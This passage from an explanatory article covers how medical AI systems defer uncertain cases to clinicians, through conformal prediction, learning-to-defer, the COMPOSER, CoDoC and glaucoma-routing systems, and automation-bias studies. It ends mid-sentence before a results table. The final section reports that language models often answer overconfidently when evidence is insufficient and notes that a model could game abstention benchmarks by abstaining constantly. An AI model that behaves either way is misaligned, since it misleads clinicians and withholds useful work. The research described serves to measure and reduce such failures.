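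The variance therefore showed that something had changed, but not which Dijon slides were safe to answer. Accuracy on the slides that passed the cut-off was as low as on the whole test set, so roughly a third of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. The test was small, with 24 slides from each hospital, but it suggests that a jump in the deferral rate is more useful as a warning about a whole hospital than as a filter for individual patients. A hospital that saw the rate rise from 10% to 50% should stop using the system until its developers have retrained it on local slides. In the researchers' earlier experiments, training on slides from both hospitals had solved the problem.

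An eye-image classifier failed in a similar way in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026). Its developers set a confidence threshold that should have made 95% of its answers correct, then applied the same threshold to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD:

| Test images | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers | Wrong answers per 100 images |
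|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 88% | 94.7% | 5 |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% | 10 |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% | 20 |

The system deferred more of the outside images, but not nearly enough. The developers also corrected its probabilities for the different mix of diseases in each collection. On JSIEC, this improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for all eight systems. On RFMiD, in a test limited to shared diseases, it made the separation worse for six of the eight. A correction that helps at one hospital may therefore do harm at another, and a hospital needs labelled local cases to tell which will happen.

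### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the classifier didn't train on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on each of the 99 patients and compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the correct diagnosis fits. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it.
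2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and keep those at or below the cut-off.

The 90th smallest score is the right cut-off because the new patient brings the total to 100. If that patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. With $n$ calibration patients and an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.

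If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph with 84% for a mole, 11% for melanoma and 4% for basal cell carcinoma gets the set {mole}. If the probabilities for the same three diagnoses are 50%, 40% and 10%, the set is {mole, melanoma}. When a set contains several diagnoses, the classifier can't rule out any of them, and the hospital could pass the patient to a clinician with the list.

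The set can also be empty. A more accurate classifier might have a cut-off of 0.4, which admits only diagnoses with a probability of at least 60%. The photograph with 50%, 40% and 10% would then get no diagnosis, because two diseases fit it and neither reaches 60%. If the score instead measures distance from the training examples of each disease, an empty set means that the patient resembles none of them, which is closer to an "unknown" answer. An empty set does not mean that the patient is healthy in either case.

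The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the system can miss a particular disease more than 10% of the time. If 95% of patients have moles and the other 5% have melanoma, the hospital reaches 90% overall when the set includes "mole" for 92% of the mole patients and "melanoma" for only 52% of the melanoma patients. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each disease, but each cut-off needs calibration cases of that disease. With fewer than nine cases, the system must include the disease in every set to guarantee 90%.

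The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to the patients who get a single diagnosis. Suppose 40 of 100 patients get a set of every disease, which can't be wrong, and 60 get a single diagnosis that is right for 50 of them. Across all 100 patients, the system's answer includes the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but the single diagnoses are right only 83% of the time.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration groups. If a hospital's calibration group has only 99 patients, the true figure there could easily be 85% or 94%.

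Finally, the guarantee requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients. A different scanner can break it, and the set never contains the right diagnosis for a patient with an unseen condition. If 20% of patients have such conditions and the guarantee holds at exactly 90% for everyone else, the set contains the right diagnosis for only 72% of all patients.

### COMPOSER and its "indeterminate" patients

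*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego that uses a conformal test to decide whether to make a prediction. Every hour, COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. Before making an estimate, it condenses these data into a list of features and compares them with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without.

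The nonconformity score is low when a patient's features point in a similar direction to those in the reference set. For each set, COMPOSER then calculates

$$p = \frac{\text{number of reference examples at least as atypical as the patient}}{\text{number of reference examples}}$$

If 30 of 1,000 reference examples are at least as atypical as the patient, $p$ is 3%. COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score only when $p$ is 5% or less for both reference sets.

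The developers selected the reference examples by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, and tuned the selection to avoid missing sepsis. Because the examples aren't a random sample, the usual conformal guarantee doesn't apply, and the 5% cut-off doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary patients are labelled indeterminate. In tests on more than 500,000 patients from two health systems, COMPOSER gave that label to about 20% of the hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. Typically, 1.1% of septic patients had only indeterminate predictions during the relevant hours.

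COMPOSER's developers say its conformal test greatly reduces false alarms. In intensive care at the outside hospital, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. But the two models also handle old and missing measurements differently, so the conformal test may not account for the whole reduction. The share of alarms that were correct was almost the same for both models, 24.3% against 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold difference in false alarms.

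Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating the causes of indeterminate results so that, for example, a patient with too little data could get more laboratory tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system with a second step for patients whose COMPOSER risk falls in an uncertain range, in which a language model considers 19 conditions, including sepsis and others that resemble it, such as a blood clot in the lung.

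In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied the introduction of COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Nurses saw an alert when a patient's risk passed a threshold. The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for season, patient numbers, age and illness predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%).

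Much of that benefit depends on the prediction. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw drop was 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The remaining 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. That is plausible, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. But the study had no hospital without COMPOSER to compare against over the same months. The drop was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. The launch also came with staff training and new attention to sepsis, which might have helped without any software. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

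Even if the full benefit is real, it is the effect of the whole alert. The study didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that lacks the indeterminate label, so it can't show whether recognising unfamiliar patients saved anyone.

### Who the system defers and who it wrongly keeps

A deferral rule can treat a group of patients badly by deferring them more often, which may mean a longer wait, or by letting through confident but wrong answers about them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied the second problem in five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays that a model had to check for fluid around the lungs.

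Doctors often drain fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid can learn to rely on tubes and other devices instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device, and these patients matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. As the researchers deferred more of the uncertain X-rays, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the group where the model did worst sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

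Deferral can lower a model's accuracy on a group that it usually gets wrong. Suppose that among 100 patients with fluid and no device, the model is confidently right about 20, confidently wrong about 30, and unsure about 50, half of whom it gets right. Its accuracy is 45%, but if it defers the 50 uncertain patients, its accuracy on the rest is only 40%. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how confidence is distributed, deferral steadily raises accuracy for groups that the model gets right more than half the time and lowers it for groups that it gets right less than half the time.

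Even when deferral helped every group, it helped some much more than others. In a task on pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When the researchers first trained the models to be about equally accurate for all groups, deferral helped every group. That training requires someone to identify the groups in advance, and a hospital may not know to group patients by whether they have chest tubes.

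Those groups were defined by diagnosis and device. There is less evidence about deferral and demographic groups in medicine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't cover deferral. The nearest evidence concerns the threshold between "disease" and "no disease". In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models on more than 700,000 images. Within a hospital, chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well in each racial group, but their error rates at a shared threshold differed between groups. If confidence scores differ between groups in the same way, a single deferral threshold would send more patients from one group to a clinician.

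Outside medicine, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing gaps when a model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced errors but not the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups. The Google skin study reported results by skin type, but only for novelty detection, and it included very few patients with dark skin.

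### Unfamiliar seizures

Unequal treatment can also occur between individual patients. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, from November 2026, tested for this in EEG recordings of brain activity from 206 patients with epilepsy. The researchers cut the seizures into 15-second windows and trained a network on common seizure types. They then tested whether they could use seven scores to recognise four rare types that were not in the training data, such as absence seizures, in which a person briefly loses awareness.

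The best score, Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC of 66%. Softmax was worst at 55%, so its strong record at catching misdiagnoses of known conditions didn't extend to unseen ones here. The differences among the leading scores were no larger than the variation between training runs. When the researchers instead hid one of the common seizure types and tested on new patients, every score had an AUROC between 54% and 58%, barely better than guessing. The network was also only moderately accurate on the types it knew, at 55% to 74%, which limits how well any score computed from it could perform.

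The fairness analysis set each threshold to reject 10% of the familiar windows and calculated how often the system rejected each patient's windows of a hidden seizure type. The rate was close to zero for most patients but high for a few. The system would therefore alert a clinic to unfamiliar seizures in a few patients and almost never in the rest. GHOST, a score designed to treat classes more evenly, wasn't significantly fairer than the energy score, although some comparisons involved as few as eight patients.

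In some of its successes, the energy score may have been responding to an unfamiliar person's brain activity rather than to an unfamiliar type of seizure. For one hidden type, its AUROC was 60% on patients who were new to the network but 51% on patients whose other seizures had been in the training data. A score that responds to the person would miss a new type of seizure in a patient the clinic already knows.

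## What happens after a case is handed to a clinician

Deferring a patient helps only if the clinician is likely to do better than the model on that patient. A low confidence score means the model may be wrong, but the clinician may be just as likely to be wrong. Knowing that the system deferred the case may also change the clinician's decision.

### Deferring only where the clinician can help

Suppose a skin classifier gives two patients the same probabilities, 55% for a mole and 45% for melanoma. Patient A's lesion is hard to judge in the photograph but easy in person, and dermatologists are right about such lesions 90% of the time. Patient B has a borderline lesion on which dermatologists disagree, and they are right only 50% of the time. Chow's rule would treat them identically because it depends only on the model's confidence. But deferring patient A raises the chance of a correct diagnosis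 from 55% to 90%, while deferring patient B lowers it to 50% and uses up an appointment.

Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, builds this comparison into training. The developers need the true diagnosis $y_i$ of each past patient, the model's answer $h_i$ and the clinician's answer $m_i$. They then look for a model and a deferral rule that together minimise the average loss of the whole team:

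$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(1-r_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h_i \neq y_i] + r_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}[m_i \neq y_i] + c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers patient $i$ and 0 if it answers, each bracketed condition counts 1 when it is true, and $c$ is the cost of the clinician's time. If $q$ is the clinician's chance of being right about a patient, the best rule is to defer when

$$q - p_{\max} > c$$

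For a clinician who is always right, $q$ is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. With a review cost of 0.05, the system should defer patient A and keep patient B. It should also defer some patients about whom it is fairly confident. If the model is 85% sure and clinicians are right about such cases 98% of the time, the expected gain in accuracy from a review is 0.13, which exceeds the review cost.

A network can't learn directly from this loss, because a small change in its scores usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives training no direction. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace it with a smooth penalty. They add a "defer" output to the softmax, alongside the diseases, and train the network on

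$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term applies only to patients the clinician diagnosed correctly, so the network learns to raise "defer" for similar patients. With ideal training, the disease outputs become proportional to the disease probabilities, and "defer" becomes proportional to the clinician's accuracy. For patient A, the three numbers are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.90. Dividing each by their sum gives 29% for a mole, 24% for melanoma and 47% for "defer", so the system defers. For patient B, the numbers are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, which give 37%, 30% and 33%, so the system answers "mole". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their penalty leads to the best deferral rule, a property called consistency.

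Even a perfect deferral rule can't fix cases that both the model and the clinician get wrong. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured such shared errors when volunteers and a model judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Choosing whichever answer was right for each image would have given 99.4%, so both were wrong on 0.6% of images. That is more than five times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated, which fits with people and models tending to struggle with the same pictures.

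Clinicians may also do better than the model at certain stages of a disease, rather than in the cases where the model is unsure. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. A decision rule that combined the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

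Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, found that a learned deferral rule works better if it also accounts for the model's uncertainty. In a test on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs, their version deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for ordinary learning to defer. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

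### CoDoC

Most hospitals buy their diagnostic software and can't retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google that adds a deferral rule to an existing model. CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome for each past patient, not the images. It uses this data to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right for each range of scores.

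The figures in this example are invented:

| Model's score for disease | Model right | Clinicians right | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 99.5% | 98% | Accepts the model's "no" |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 75% | 88% | Defers |
| Above 0.6 | 93% | 90% | Accepts the model's "yes" |

The deferral zone does not have to be centred on 50%, because it depends on where clinicians outperform the model. In practice, developers would also weigh misses and false alarms separately.

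On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also tried it for tuberculosis with five commercial products that read chest X-rays. With three of them, CoDoC produced 5% to 15% fewer false positives than either the product or the clinicians alone, at the same rate of missed cases.

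Because CoDoC uses only the model's score, it would defer both patient A and patient B or neither, depending on how well clinicians had done on average with lesions that scored 55%. It would also let a patient with an unseen condition and a low score pass as healthy, unless such patients were common enough in the past data to lower the model's accuracy in that range.

These results are calculations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself refers to "hypothetical medical settings". The calculations assume that clinicians would make the same decisions if a system handed them only some of the cases, but the clinicians in the records were not working with such a system.

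### Choosing among several readers

Clinicians differ in skill, and not all are available for every patient. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The system decides whether to defer an eye photograph and to whom. It combines the classifier's probabilities with an image-quality score, a novelty score and measurements of the optic nerve. One output gives the probability of deferring, and another divides that probability among the readers available for the case.

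The training objective compares the cost of deferring with the cost of keeping the model's answer:

$$\Delta = \sum_{j} q_j\,(C_j + \gamma\kappa_j) - C_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of the case that goes to reader $j$, $C_j$ is the loss from that reader's errors, $\kappa_j$ is the penalty for the reader's time, $\gamma$ sets how heavily time counts, and $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the loss from the model's errors. Deferring is better when $\Delta$ is negative. Suppose keeping the model's answer has an expected loss of 0.6. A glaucoma specialist has an error loss of 0.10 and a time penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.45. A general ophthalmologist has an error loss of 0.20 and a time penalty of 0.10, for a total of 0.30. The case should go to the general ophthalmologist, who is less accurate but has the lowest total.

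Zhan tested the system on 899 images from China, India and Singapore, with 12 readers and a classifier trained only on the Chinese images.

| | Model alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 96.0% |
| Sensitivity | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 72.5% | 97.3% |
| Share of images deferred | 0% | 43.7% |

Routing greatly improved accuracy but increased the number of missed cases. The published rates imply that the model alone missed 9 of 133 people with glaucoma and wrongly flagged 211 of the other 766. With routing, the team missed 15 and wrongly flagged 21. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Zhan's figures imply a penalty of about 2 for a miss and 1.5 for a false alarm. The penalty for a miss seems low for a disease that can cause irreversible blindness. Even so, routing would reduce the total penalty unless a miss counted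 as much as more than about 32 false alarms, before accounting for the readers' time.

Much of this evidence also comes from simulated readers. The Chinese collection contains doctors' outlines of the optic nerve but not their diagnoses, so Zhan generated diagnoses from the outlines and assumed error rates. The Singapore collection has no decisions from individual readers. Only the Indian images came with real decisions, from five ophthalmologists. The same trade-off appeared on those images, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 95.8% but sensitivity fell from 92.2% to 84.3%.

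On the Singapore images, the model alone was right only 49.1% of the time. Routing raised accuracy to 92.6%, but it deferred 80% of the images to the readers.

### Past decisions and limited time

To train a deferral rule, a hospital needs enough patients for whom it has the model's score, a clinician's unaided decision, and a reliable diagnosis. If clinicians were right about 40 of 50 past patients in some range of scores, their true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. That range is too wide to show whether they outperform a model that is right 78% of the time. Estimates for individual clinicians or rare diseases would be even less certain, and there are no past decisions for a disease that nobody at the hospital has seen.

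Records of past readings can also be misleading. A radiologist who read an X-ray last year may have known the patient's history, which a colleague who receives a deferred image may lack. A radiologist who used to read a mix of easy and difficult cases would now receive mostly difficult ones, and might tire sooner or become more suspicious.

A deferral rule can also use far more of clinicians' time than necessary. When Zhan trained the router to penalise only diagnostic errors, without the penalty for readers' time or the other controls, it deferred 96% of images and was slightly less accurate than the full version. Removing only the time penalty raised deferral from 48% to 52% and did not change accuracy. With a budget, most of the gain in accuracy came at lower deferral rates. Accuracy was 89.7% when 20% of images were deferred, 94.2% at 34%, and 94.7% at 48%, so the last increase added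 14 reviews per 100 patients for half a percentage point of accuracy.

A deferral rule can also overload one reader. An older method in the same comparison sent 88% of its deferred images to a single reader, while Zhan's router sent 25% to its busiest reader. A reader's past accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy under several times the usual workload.

### Clinicians who know that the AI has abstained

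Researchers had good reason to want software to withhold doubtful predictions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Distrust of machines doesn't reliably prevent this. Bondi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI below advice labelled as human, although people had written all of it. Wrong advice still lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of experiments on many kinds of task, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People sometimes relied on AI too much and sometimes too little.

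In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether withholding wrong predictions solves the problem. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them hospital doctors and the rest mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The clinicians reviewed online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45. Each description included the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

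Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one of the conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. After the three cases without AI, this second group had to confirm that the message was neutral, meaning that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

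The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
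| Absent conditions wrongly diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. But clinicians made a different mix of errors than they did without AI. After an abstention, they missed 46 of 100 conditions that were present, up from 39, and wrongly diagnosed 21 of 100 that were absent, down from 27. They seem to have become more willing to answer "no", which makes misses more common but leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

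The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% in relative terms. That increase is also more worrying, because Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that failing to treat a cause of respiratory failure may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have. In a later analysis of the same survey, the rise was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

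Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the abstention to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check. They may have focused on the conditions for which the AI showed a prediction, because those came to mind more easily. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and pushed them into slower, more analytical reasoning, which some research links to diagnostic errors. The third explanation is the least convincing. Clinicians rated the cases as harder by only 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and worse reasoning should have increased wrong diagnoses as well as missed ones. Either of the other two would lead clinicians to say more often that a condition was absent.

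The study has several weaknesses. Clinicians assessed descriptions of patients in a 20-minute survey, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to the later misses. Those misses were also more common among clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. Some clinicians saw the same patient twice because of a programming error, but removing the repeats didn't change the results.

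The hand-picked abstentions matter most, because no real system can identify exactly which of its predictions are wrong. It would show some wrong predictions, causing the harm in the middle column of the table, and withhold many correct ones. Withholding correct predictions would also hurt, because they raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85% on the conditions the AI got right. The 64% therefore comes from an almost ideal abstention rule, and ordinary confidence thresholds would probably do worse.

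If the effect is real, deferral rules trained on unaided decisions overestimate how many conditions clinicians will find. In this survey, where a rule predicted that clinicians would find 61 of 100 deferred conditions, they would have found 54. Developers could correct for this by training the rule on decisions collected from clinicians who know that the system has deferred.

### A case where the announcement helped

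The wildlife experiment points the other way. Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 80 photographs that their model had deferred. Twenty came with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

Hiding the prediction made sense for these images, because the researchers had balanced them so that the model was correct on only half of them. Telling people that the AI was unsure helped, perhaps because it prompted them to search the picture again for a distant or camouflaged animal.

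The difference between the two tasks may explain the opposite results. The wildlife participants had one question per image, so when the AI deferred without a prediction, they had no other question to attend to. The clinicians had three questions per patient and could see the AI's predictions for some but not others. If so, a system that hands over a whole X-ray may be safer than one that reports two findings and abstains on a third. The comparison can't settle this, because the participants, the tasks and the consequences of an error all differed. An experiment could test it by giving clinicians the same patients with either one or all of the predictions missing.

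### Handing over guidance with the case

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that deferral gives clinicians a ready-made answer when the model is confident and no help when the case is difficult. They propose that the machine write guidance to help the clinician reach a diagnosis, and never give one itself. They report promising but preliminary results on a medical task. Clinicians still have to decide every case, so the approach does not reduce the number they review.

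Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combine guidance with deferral. Their language model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the lower spine. It answers the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to a person, along with its estimated probability that the narrowing is present, the best reason for thinking so and the best reason against.

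Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them a specialist in spinal disorders, answered the 30 most uncertain of 540 test questions. After answering each question, they moved on if they agreed with the model. If they disagreed, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than they or the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

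This is encouraging because it suggests that participants weighed the arguments instead of giving in. But the study had no group that saw the model's answer without the reasons. Learning that the model disagreed might have been enough to make participants reread the report and correct a slip. Participants also had no way to fix an error they shared with the model. And they were not clinicians, so the gain might be smaller for a spine radiologist, who has less to learn from the guidance.

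Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the guidance may be the most useful part of the design, because it lets them form a view before the model's prediction can influence it. The safety net in German breast screening did the same. Asking first takes longer than showing the guidance at once.

### Hiding poor predictions with an auditor model

A system can also withhold a poor prediction without telling the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, train a second model, the auditor, to detect when the main model is likely to be wrong or very uncertain. The clinician sees a prediction only if it passes the audit.

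One study tested the idea on emergency department records from hospitals in Nashville and Boston. In the triage task, the main model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In the discharge task, it predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. The clinicians' decisions came from the records, but their reactions to the AI were simulated. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always changed their minds for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic illnesses or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for everyone else.

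The table gives AUROCs, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Every prediction shown | Poor predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 77.2% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 80.4% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 81.1% |
| Discharge, Nashville | 90.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Discharge, Boston | 92.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 91.7% |

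The discharge task, where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, was the only one in which hiding some predictions worked better than showing them all. Even there, hiding predictions was 0.9 points better than clinicians alone in Nashville and 1.0 point worse in Boston, so a hospital could have got almost the same result by switching the AI off. In triage, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the auditor hid predictions that would have helped them. It did the same when the researchers replaced the model with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time.

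The simulation also can't show how clinicians react when a prediction is hidden, because it assumes they decide exactly as before. The respiratory-failure survey casts doubt on that assumption. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and add that clinicians might come to trust visible predictions too much as they learn that these have passed a check. That trust would be misplaced if the patients or the main model changed and nobody updated the auditor. The researchers recommend a trial comparing no AI, AI for every patient, and AI with some predictions hidden.

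### Asking for more information

Handing over patient B's case, with or without guidance, achieves little because the model and the dermatologist are both close to guessing, and the patient needs a biopsy. Zhan argues that the useful question in the clinic is often what to do next, which may be another scan or test, but the glaucoma router chooses only between the model and the readers.

A system could make that choice by adding further tests to its list of options. Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, and a biopsy counts as a loss of 0.1 and is right 97% of the time. For patient B, the expected loss is 0.45 for answering "mole", at least 0.50 for a dermatologist's opinion, and 0.13 for the biopsy. For patient A, the dermatologist's opinion has an expected loss of 0.15, including 0.05 for the review. This is close to the biopsy's 0.13, so a small change in the loss assigned to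 the review or the biopsy could change which option is better.

Some products already do some of this, such as the thyroid ultrasound system that can suggest further views when its probability is near 50%. There is less evidence for such prompts than for deferral itself, because none of the experiments on clinicians described above tested a system that could give them. A trial would need to count the extra tests as well as the extra correct diagnoses, because a system that recommends a biopsy whenever its prediction is uncertain could be accurate and still do harm.

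## Whether language models answer, ask for more or defer

A language model writes its diagnosis in words, so it can name any disease in its training data, including Merkel cell carcinoma, which is missing from Mihm's list. It may still fail to do so, as small models did when Jiang and colleagues tested them on very rare diseases.

A classifier's "unknown" means that the patient's disease is probably not among its classes. A language model has no fixed list of diagnoses, so declining to answer is instead a judgement that the evidence doesn't yet support a diagnosis or that the model's own diagnosis is unreliable. If a patient with chest pain hasn't had an ECG, the model should ask for one. If all the test results are available and two diagnoses still fit, it should defer to a clinician.

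### Three confidence signals

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways to measure a language model's uncertainty.

**Stated confidence** is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Getting it takes little extra computation and works with any model. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the figure need not match how often the model is right.

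**Token probability** comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for each one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product

$$p(y) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is one token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $x$ the patient's record. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that this is the probability of a piece of text and not of the diagnosis it expresses. Suppose a model gives 40% to "heart attack", 35% to "myocardial infarction" and 25% to "pulmonary embolism". The first two are the same disease, so its probability is 75%, but a system that looked only at the top answer would see 40% and might defer.

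Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same diagnosis. If four of five runs name pulmonary embolism, agreement is 80%. Differences in wording don't affect this measure, provided a program can match synonyms. But repeated runs multiply the computation needed, and agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Savage and colleagues tested stated confidence, token probability and agreement between repeated answers on GPT and LLaMA models. They found agreement the most useful, and stated confidence consistently too high. Tang and Chen read the wider literature as showing that neither stated confidence nor token probability is a good guide to whether a medical model is right. They propose giving the model a list of candidate answers and training it to output a probability for each. Compared with a model trained to write its answers as text, their model reduced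 one measure of calibration error by a factor of 9 to 126 on three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. It also had more training targets per image, so the list may not account for all of the improvement. Using a list also brings back the problem of unseen conditions.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, compared a probability of this kind, which their system Decision2Care gives as its confidence after a single work-up, with agreement among five runs of MIRA-v2, an agent built on a language model. The AUROC for separating right diagnoses from wrong ones was 83.1% for the single probability and 82.7%, 83.0% or 87.0% for agreement, depending on the language model. All three differences could be due to chance. Five runs of MIRA-v2 on each of 546 patients cost between $103 and $399, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

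### Diagnosing too early and abstaining too often

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha and colleagues (2026) removed information from multiple-choice medical questions and found that models often stayed overconfident. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, summarise that study as showing that models that diagnose well don't necessarily abstain when they should. They also describe MedQAbstain, a 2026 benchmark by Cocchieri and colleagues, in which models often answered even when given an explicit option to abstain.

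A model could do well on such tests by abstaining all the time. Safe-Psych, a benchmark that Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built from 1,048 notes at a Romanian psychiatric hospital, therefore counts unnecessary abstentions too. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then gave the notes to nine models and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. These are the results for the four models they ran five times:

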